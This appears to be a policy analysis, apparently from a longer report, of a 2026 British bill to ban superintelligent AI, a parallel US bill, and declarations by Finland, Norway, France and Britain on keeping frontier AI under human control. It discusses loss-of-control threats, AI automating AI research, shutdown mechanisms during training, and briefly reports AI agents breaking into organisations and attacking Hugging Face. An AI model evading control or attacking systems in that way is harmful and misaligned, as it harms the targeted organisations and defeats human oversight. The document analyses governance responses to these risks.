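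An improvement would count as material if an expert in testing AI would conclude that it was from the available evidence. The Home Secretary could specify tests and thresholds, but a court would not have to treat the results as conclusive. AISI would probably provide much of the evidence, and could do so before a company finished training a model. Programming would cause the most difficulty, because a model that writes better software is usually also better at finding flaws in it. The draft requires precautions against this kind of transfer between skills, so it could restrict the general-purpose models that companies already sell.

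The draft is clearer about AI that does AI research. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister read from a letter he had received in November, in which AISI warned that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The draft would still let engineers use AI assistants, but it would forbid them to pursue research in which an AI system influenced the goals, designs or methods unless someone had approved these before each important stage.

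A prosecutor could rely on the laboratory's records, which would show who had chosen each experiment, and would not need to prove that an automated researcher could overpower the state. The ban would also apply while the company was still trying to build the system. Its weak point is human approval, because the draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines precursor skills but does not repeat that wording for automated research. A company might therefore stay within the law by having an engineer approve dozens of AI-written plans each morning without understanding them.

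AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, would remain legal because it cannot overcome any public authority and has none of the precursor skills. A system that designs new proteins might come closer to being prohibited, since the precursor skills include developing biological weapons. But the draft covers only systems that can do this without meaningful human direction. It would cover an agent that chose a toxin, designed it and ordered the ingredients, but not a tool that answers a chemist's questions. Officials would have to test for that skill before release, because the first proof of it outside the laboratory could be an attack.

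Other narrow systems might be illegal. The draft's description of automated AI research includes designing specialised AI chips, so a company could not develop software to design them without human approval at each stage, even if the software could do nothing else.

The bans also bind the government, and the draft contains no exemption for security research. As written, it would prevent British intelligence agencies from building AI that hacks by itself. It could also hinder testing at AISI, which tries to bring out a model's full hacking ability. An exemption for AISI would be easy to justify, but one for the intelligence agencies would be more awkward because Britain would be asking other countries to give up something it was keeping.

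### The case for going first

Sobel told MPs that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he argues that ASI would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. If he is right, Britain would lose nothing worth having by giving up ASI, though it might lose some of the research that leads towards it. He also quotes Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, who thinks the best plan is for the world not to build ASI yet.

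A guest commentary for RUSI adds that AISI tests models only with the companies' consent and cannot protect Britain if someone builds ASI. It recommends a British ban, followed by a coalition of states that would work for a global ban.

None of these supporters expects a British law to be enough on its own. The RUSI commentary says Britain cannot solve the problem alone, and ControlAI calls a domestic ban "a first step toward an international agreement". Sobel admits his bill "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement", but says it would force the government to confront the danger.

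The bill would give Britain little direct protection, because an uncontrolled ASI in California would threaten Britain as much as one in London. It would be more useful as preparation for a treaty. MIRI's draft treaty mainly limits computation, whereas the British bill would regulate what AI systems can do. Officials would have to write tests for precursor skills and try out inspections at a working frontier laboratory, which would give treaty negotiators experience that no country without such a laboratory could provide. That benefit would disappear if DeepMind moved its frontier work abroad before inspections began.

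### Why the government refused

Before Sobel proposed his bill, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, acknowledged considerable uncertainty about superintelligence in a written answer but said the government must take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about its plans for an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for supporting him (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, began with the benefits advanced AI could bring to British science, public services and economic growth (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

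The government opposed Sobel's bill from the day he introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was still exploring narrower measures against threats to national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of the bill. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing". The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

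The letter shows that some experienced politicians are concerned about ASI, but only about one in twenty members of the two Houses signed it. More politicians have backed ControlAI's general campaign. Sobel counted over 125 who recognised superintelligence as a threat and supported binding rules for the most powerful AI, but a politician can do both without supporting this ban.

The government gave a fuller explanation when it rejected a separate proposal from members of the House of Lords for a "kill switch", which would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office replied that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere. This is a weak argument against an emergency power, since shutting down a dangerous system in Britain could be worthwhile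 even if others continued to run abroad. It is a better reason to doubt that Sobel's bill would slow the race, but Sobel does not claim it would without a treaty.

A more serious objection is that the draft combines vague boundaries with severe penalties. DeepMind's lawyers could not be sure which improvements a court would consider material, and its managers would risk life imprisonment if they guessed wrong. If DeepMind moved the work to California to avoid that risk, AISI might lose some of its contact with the laboratory and know less about the most advanced systems than it does now.

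To encourage openness, the draft would protect whistleblowers and reduce the risk of prosecution for people who report accidents. However, the government would have six months to set up these protections, while the criminal offences would take effect after three. Parliament could fix this by bringing both into force together. It would also need to correct some cross-references, because the draft attaches the fine for ignoring precautions to a subsection that creates no offence.

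Scientific uncertainty makes it harder to decide whether the bill's benefits justify its drawbacks. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what risks AI poses and how likely they are. Someone who thinks ASI is decades away will see little benefit in making DeepMind's work legally risky now. Someone who expects it within a few years may still support the bill, but would want to know why it would influence California more than a British warning backed by AISI's evidence would.

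### What became of the bill

Sobel introduced his bill under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's support. The second reading of Sobel's bill, when MPs first debate its general principles, was due on Friday 13 November. Ten-minute rule bills usually come near the end of a Friday's business, when a single MP can block them by objecting.

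Davies described a debate due on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. If that is correct, MPs did not debate Sobel's bill on the 13th. The bill will lapse when the session ends unless Parliament passes it first.

Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, was to lead the debate on the 19th. He planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, limits on "runaway machine intelligence" and British leadership through the G20. This kind of backbench debate cannot change the law, but a minister must respond to it in public.

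### A regulator able to stop training

The day before Lake's debate, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, an influential group of MPs, proposed a different law. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any power to stop unsafe development. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Like the government, it sees AI as a source of growth, and it calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

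According to a summary by SCL, an association for technology lawyers, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator separate from AISI, with the power to pause high-risk training, prevent a model's release and suspend services already in use. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits.

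This regulator could stop a training run until the developer showed that the model was safe, without having to decide whether it was superintelligent. That would cause less trouble for a company like DeepMind than a ban with life sentences. It would also give Britain more influence over American companies, because the regulator could keep unsafe foreign models out of the British market even if they were far from ASI. Sobel's bill would make it a crime to deploy ASI in Britain, but its other restrictions mostly concern how companies develop AI there.

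A supporter of Sobel's bill would object that the regulator could eventually approve superintelligence, since ministers would set the limits on risk and companies would press them to allow more. Like Sobel's ban, the regulator would also be unable to stop training in California. The committee recommends that ministers publish their aims for the G20 presidency within three months and assess the options for a treaty, but it insists that international talks must not delay safeguards at home. It therefore agrees with Sobel that Britain should move first, but wants it to regulate AI rather than prohibit superintelligence.

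It is unclear whether Sobel's campaign moved the government. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that on 30 November Burnham called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, which he hopes to secure through a "Manchester Compact". Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, said its report had already set out many of the same principles. But Burnham had received AISI's letter the day before, and its warning about AI building AI explains the timing more directly than a backbench bill he had rejected in September.

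### The American bill

Two weeks after Sobel introduced his bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the US bill's main provisions, and a summary from Sanders's office adds the penalty for companies.

| | British bill | American bill |
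|---|---|---|
| Definition of ASI | AI that can seriously damage national security by overcoming the authorities | AI that surpasses humans in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Work that falls short of ASI | Precautions against improving dangerous skills, and a ban on automated AI research | A pause on models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new department has staff and safety rules, and restrictions on systems that could help create ASI |
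| Who enforces it | The Home Secretary | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Main penalty for companies | A fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is higher | A "corporate death penalty" |

The American bill would slow the race far more, because most frontier developers would have to stop training their largest models at once. But it is very unlikely to pass soon. The Trump administration wants fewer restrictions on AI, and both bills went to committees in September. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive his bill when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

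Although the American bill came second, there is little reason to think Sobel inspired it. In the week of his speech, Pinsent Masons noted that TIME magazine already expected Sanders to introduce a bill, so the Americans had probably begun work before Britain set an example. Both bills ban ASI, restrict work that could lead to it and seek international agreement, but they define ASI differently and would restrain today's models by different means. The American threshold of 10²⁵ operations matches the one in the EU's AI Act, which might reflect European influence or just a preference for round numbers.

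The similarities may also be due to ControlAI, which says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. American lawmakers may have had some influence on the British bill too. Before introducing it, Sobel welcomed the news that they were considering powers to shut down dangerous AI, and used it to support his own proposal for a kill switch.

Similar bills in Canada, Germany or any other middle power would be equally weak evidence of British influence, because one campaign can give drafts to several parliaments.

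## Joint declarations by middle powers and the responses of Washington and Beijing

No government has adopted a ban like the one in Sobel's bill, but leaders of at least 24 states endorsed weaker texts on advanced AI in the autumn of 2026. Finland and Norway launched one on 21 September, and France hosted the talks that produced another on 9 November. Britain proposed a third on 30 November. All three aim to keep AI under human control, mainly through testing and openness about risks. None of them uses the word "superintelligence", and a company could build a superintelligent system without breaching their terms as long as it kept control of it.

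| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Paris Call | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September | 9 November | Proposed on 30 November |
| Signatories | Leaders of 20 states and the president of the European Commission at launch | Nine states and nine companies | None yet |
| What companies should do | Test models before release and give independent evaluators access | Disclose risks, support independent evaluation and be able to shut models down | Disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work |
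| What governments should do | Coordinate standards, share incident reports and explore a new international institution | Build a common testing framework, share warnings and protect whistleblowers | Agree on four guardrails through the G20 |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None | Not specified |

### The call by Finland and Norway

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their call in New York as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is signed by leaders and foreign ministers of 20 states and by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which brings the total to 22 names. Some news outlets mistakenly reported this as 22 countries. Stubb's announcement, the President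 of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives the number of countries as 20. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

France was not on the launch list, although some reports counted it as a signatory. Three days later, ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reported that France still had not signed and suggested that it might prefer to start its own initiative, as it did in November.

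The launch signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign, and South Korea, Taiwan and New Zealand were not on the launch list either. Of the governments with the most control over chips and chipmaking equipment, only the Netherlands had signed. The 20 launch states have about 15% of world GDP but only about 6% of world population, according to IMF and UN estimates. Even if all 20 joined the coalition that Conjecture and ControlAI propose, they would be too few to bring it into force.

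The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. Only governments, however, can make such testing mandatory by law. The leaders want governments to agree on common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help verify them and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

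The proposal about thresholds comes closest to a position on superintelligence. Governments could set a threshold well short of ASI, so that they would have to meet before anyone built ASI. But the signatories did not name any thresholds or specify what states would have to do once they met. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate these details and the new institution. The signatories also do not ask anyone to slow down.

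Some of the vagueness was deliberate. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Stubb told Politico he would prefer a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved, a reference to President Trump's dislike of the organisation. Stubb believes guardrails would be in the interest of both the United States and China. Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the subject, because those groups are more focused than the UN.

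The IAEA is a better precedent for opponents of superintelligence than the call's mild wording suggests. States founded it in 1957, 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and its inspectors later checked compliance with that treaty. A weak AI institution could have trained staff and working procedures by the time governments wanted a ban. However, the IAEA's founders also told it to promote nuclear energy. An AI agency with a similar double purpose might help spread the technology that a ban was meant to restrict.

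### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron was working on AI safety before Finland and Norway launched their call. At the G7 summit in June, he urged wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). He called the American order that had just cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models "strictly nationalist", and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

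The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which came out of Macron's talks, serves both aims. It begins with a "common responsibility in building advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe, secure and widely available. A government that signed it could still oppose ASI, but would have to explain why "advanced" AI does not include ASI.

Official lists of the signatories differ. The Canadian prime minister's office released the first, which had six states, ten companies and four civil-society groups, as reported in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the day after the talks, is more complete for states, listing Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including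 Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which was on the Canadian list. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

Only five of the nine states had been on the September launch list. The other 15 launch states, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, were missing. They may not have been in the remote meeting of selected leaders that produced the Paris Call, which remains open for signature. Their absence therefore doesn't establish that they objected to the more detailed commitments.

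The companies make the most useful commitments. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise mechanisms to shut down any model under their control, "including during training and internal use". The September call asked for tests only before a model's release, so it might not have covered a system that a company kept in its own laboratories. If a model tried to break out during training, OpenAI would now be expected to have a working off switch, though the company would still decide when to use it.

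Other promises have more exceptions. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already lets AISI test its models might not have to change anything. Developers also acknowledge the danger that people will strip the safeguards from models anyone can download, but they want to preserve the benefits of releasing models this way.

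Governments agree to develop a common framework for testing models for dangers such as hacking, weapons development and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and give whistleblowers a safe way to report serious risks. They also recognise a need for laws on who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including in another country. Together with researchers and developers, they commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and running early warning systems. They want to build on existing reporting arrangements and leave open whether a new "cooperation mechanism" would help.

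Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency gave no timetable for these commitments and no penalties for breaking them. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Canada could therefore require a test that Japan did not, and both would still be meeting their commitments.

Shared testing may be the best way for the Paris Call to influence Washington. The signatories want to use the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies that the United States helped found in 2024. American officials could therefore adopt a test developed by the network's members without Trump signing anything. A reliable test for loss of control would also help states verify any future treaty.

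Two of the signatories, Britain and Norway, have already gone further. Three days after the Paris talks, their ministers agreed to explore closer cooperation between AISI and its Norwegian counterpart on testing and on the risks of advanced AI. But both governments want to expand advanced AI as well as control it. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* puts cooperation on computing infrastructure first and also covers joint development of military AI.

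### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham did not sign the September call, and ChannelNews reported that he preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Stanciuc reported that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the presidency. His statement on 30 November gave this plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street describes as follows:

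1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail could amount to a ban on superintelligence. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, as Sobel and MIRI believe, then a government that enforced the guardrail strictly could not let anyone build it until researchers solved that problem. Many Americans told the Future of Life Institute's pollsters they wanted something close to this. But a company could claim to have solved the problem already, and Burnham has not said who would decide whether the claim was true.

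He also warned that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a "dangerous tipping point". None of the guardrails forbids developers from building such AI, but Sobel's bill would make unsupervised automated AI research a crime. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help evaluating their models.

The G20 includes the United States and China, which gives the compact an advantage over the other two texts. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block an agreement or insist on weakening it. Canada left objectors out of the landmine treaty, but Britain could not sensibly do the same if the objectors were the two leading developers. Britain's difficulty is to find wording that Trump will accept and that would still require American companies to do something they would not otherwise do.

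AISI will publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and his government's budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The spending is substantial, but it is weak evidence that Britain would accept losses to stop ASI, because better cyber defences would benefit the country whatever happened in the race to build it.

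### The argument over weak texts

Campaigners criticised the September call for asking too little. Three days after the launch, Aguirre (2026), the president of the Future of Life Institute, responded in *Statement* with four measures that he said every country should adopt immediately. He calls for licences that require companies to guarantee that their systems are safe and controllable before developing or releasing them. He also wants companies to be liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives. Finally, he wants governments to halt work on the most dangerous abilities, particularly AI that improves itself, and to bar companies that fail to meet basic safety requirements from their markets.

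A country could adopt all four measures without waiting for others, so Aguirre's criticism is also an argument for unilateral action. The measures' effects would vary greatly by country. A Norwegian licensing law would cover hardly any frontier development, because almost none takes place in Norway, but exclusion from the EU's market would matter to every large American company.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, also objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He said governments were losing control of the companies, not of the technology, and could regain it by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he thought the threat of prison for executives and fines in the billions would soon end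 irresponsible behaviour.

Spielkamp is right that some signatories already have more power than they asked for in New York. Seven weeks after the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, its president, von der Leyen, called on companies to accept mandatory testing. Firm enforcement would show more resolve than her signature did. Existing law would be less useful against superintelligence itself, since neither the AI Act nor a law against hacking forbids a company from building one that has not yet harmed anyone.

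A defender of the weaker texts could reply that a ban would have attracted far fewer signatures. The United Arab Emirates has tied its AI plans to American technology, so it would be unlikely to condemn the main goal of American laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic could not promise to stop developing more capable AI without abandoning their present business. By asking for less, Macron got both companies to accept that they should be able to shut down a model during training. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also endorsed the idea of a new institution, as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports. He might have found it harder to endorse a ban that most UN members had not considered.

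If the September signatories build an institution with inspectors, the extra signatures will make it more useful by broadening its membership. If they do nothing more, Washington will have learned from the call only that 20 governments favour human control of AI, which almost no government opposes. A leader who has signed a mild declaration may also use it as an excuse to reject stronger measures. That did not happen with Sobel's bill, which the British government rejected before it signed the Paris Call.

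### What Washington did

Trump's opposition to international rules on AI was clear before September. In February 2025, the United States refused to sign the declaration from an earlier AI summit in Paris. In September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A week before the Finnish-Norwegian call, Axios reported that Trump believed the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president.

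At the General Assembly on 22 September, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's statement. He was repeating a position he already held, so this was not a backlash against the call made the day before.

A week later, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise by the companies to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. He later chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

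Both the accord and the September call involve outside checks on AI companies, but the companies had offered such checks before the call. In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The accord's auditors therefore seem more like a version of what these companies had already proposed than a concession to Finland.

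Google and Meta signed the accord but not the Paris Call, although neither document is legally binding. They may have objected to something in the Paris text, or they may have cared more about pleasing the American president than the French one. Either way, middle powers cannot assume that a company will promise them what it has promised Washington.

The accord did not commit the United States to slowing down. Trump had said three days earlier that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI. If the middle powers influenced him at all in September, it was more in his willingness to discuss safety than in his willingness to race.

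Washington engaged most directly with the declarations in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris talks remotely. cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* reports that he and the British, Canadian and Japanese prime ministers took part. The United States did not sign the resulting text. Bessent may have joined because the administration had become more interested in cooperation, but a simpler explanation is that he was already dealing with frontier AI. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly brought him the finding that led to the suspension of Anthropic's models in June.

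### What Beijing did

Stubb and Støre launched their call three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Axios reported that on 25 September, the day after the meeting, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

According to the American account, both sides had agreed on the name. Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term, but the Chinese statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may only reflect translation or diplomatic taste. Or China may not have wanted to accept an American description of what the two countries were racing towards, which would fit its official emphasis on spreading less advanced AI through the economy. A dialogue with superintelligence in its name would help opponents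 of ASI only if the two governments discussed limits on building it. They could instead spend their meetings on hacking by smaller systems.

China has signed joint declarations on AI, including those of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and the 2025 Paris summit. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. Beijing might therefore stay out of a Finnish-Norwegian institution because it would prefer to lead one, rather than because it opposes international oversight.

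American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI risks in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those talks began without a campaign by middle powers, so the two governments could plausibly have resumed them in 2026 without one.

### Whether the declarations contributed

The Finnish-Norwegian call has had one traceable effect on other middle powers. The signatories of the Paris Call name it among the efforts that helped lead to their own, alongside the UN Security Council's meeting on AI and several earlier initiatives. Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, which had not been on the launch list, then signed in Paris. Their signatures are consistent with a declaration spreading by example, though France and Japan would probably have signed something similar without Stubb and Støre,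 because France had been pursuing the issue since at least June and Japan had led the G7's Hiroshima process on AI in 2023.

There is much less evidence of an effect on the great powers. The incident channel resembles the call's demand that governments share reports of serious incidents, but it also resembles Amodei's proposal at the Security Council on 23 September to notify other countries of AI incidents that threatened global security. American and Chinese officials could also easily have thought of it themselves after AI agents broke into several organisations over the summer. The channel's existence therefore does little to show which of these influences mattered.

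The agent incidents do not fully explain the timing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but Trump was still dismissing guardrails in mid-September. That month, the heads of the leading AI companies also began publicly asking for a slower pace, and Trump had a meeting with Xi that both governments wanted to present as a success. The companies' appeals explain the accord well, and the meeting explains why the dialogue began when it did. The declarations may have added to the pressure, but these developments would probably have been enough without them.

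The companies may also have influenced the declarations. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb had launched their call in response to worries from people at AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Altman had asked G7 leaders in June for an international forum to set testing standards and study AI's risks. Before his statement in November, Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. If the same executives were warning Oslo, London and Washington, similar policies in all three would suggest that the executives had influenced the governments, not that the governments had influenced one another.

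Middle powers are also limited in what they can tell the great powers. Trump can hear from Amodei and Altman directly, so he has little to learn from a Norwegian report of their worries. The letter about AI building AI that Burnham asked AISI to publish may do more to inform other governments than his guardrails do.

Dated documents from the preparations for the Trump-Xi meeting would be the best evidence about the dialogue. If a draft from early September already included an incident channel, the call could not have been its source. If officials added it in the final three days and mentioned the call in their notes, the case for influence would be much stronger. Accounts from American and Chinese negotiators would also help, though officials often prefer to credit their own leaders.

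Private diplomacy will be harder to trace. Stubb has unusually good access to Trump for the leader of a small country, and the two played golf together in Florida in 2025. He could have persuaded Trump of something in a phone call that left no public record. Even then, it would be unclear whether the other 19 states' signatures helped him or he could have made the same argument alone.

Wording would be a better guide to the declarations' influence if the great powers adopted their more distinctive ideas. Many people can independently propose incident reports and outside evaluators. An agreement to meet when AI crossed a named threshold, or an institution that gave poorer countries access to trusted evaluations, would be harder to attribute to the agent incidents. The American measures in September contained neither, and Trump had just rejected the kind of international institution that the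 signatories wanted.

Later events could also help to separate the explanations. If Washington took part in more joint testing after the Paris talks without a new incident, the talks would look more important. If it acted only after new attacks and ignored declarations in quieter months, the attacks would be the better explanation. So far the incidents, the executives' warnings and the declarations have come too close together to separate their effects.

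Only ten weeks passed between the launch of the Finnish-Norwegian call and Burnham's statement, whereas Ireland's campaign on non-proliferation took ten years to produce a treaty. AISI's proposed standards offer an earlier test of middle powers' influence, because they will be specific enough to recognise if American or Chinese negotiators adopt them. The first opportunity is the G20 meeting in Miami, which Trump will host.
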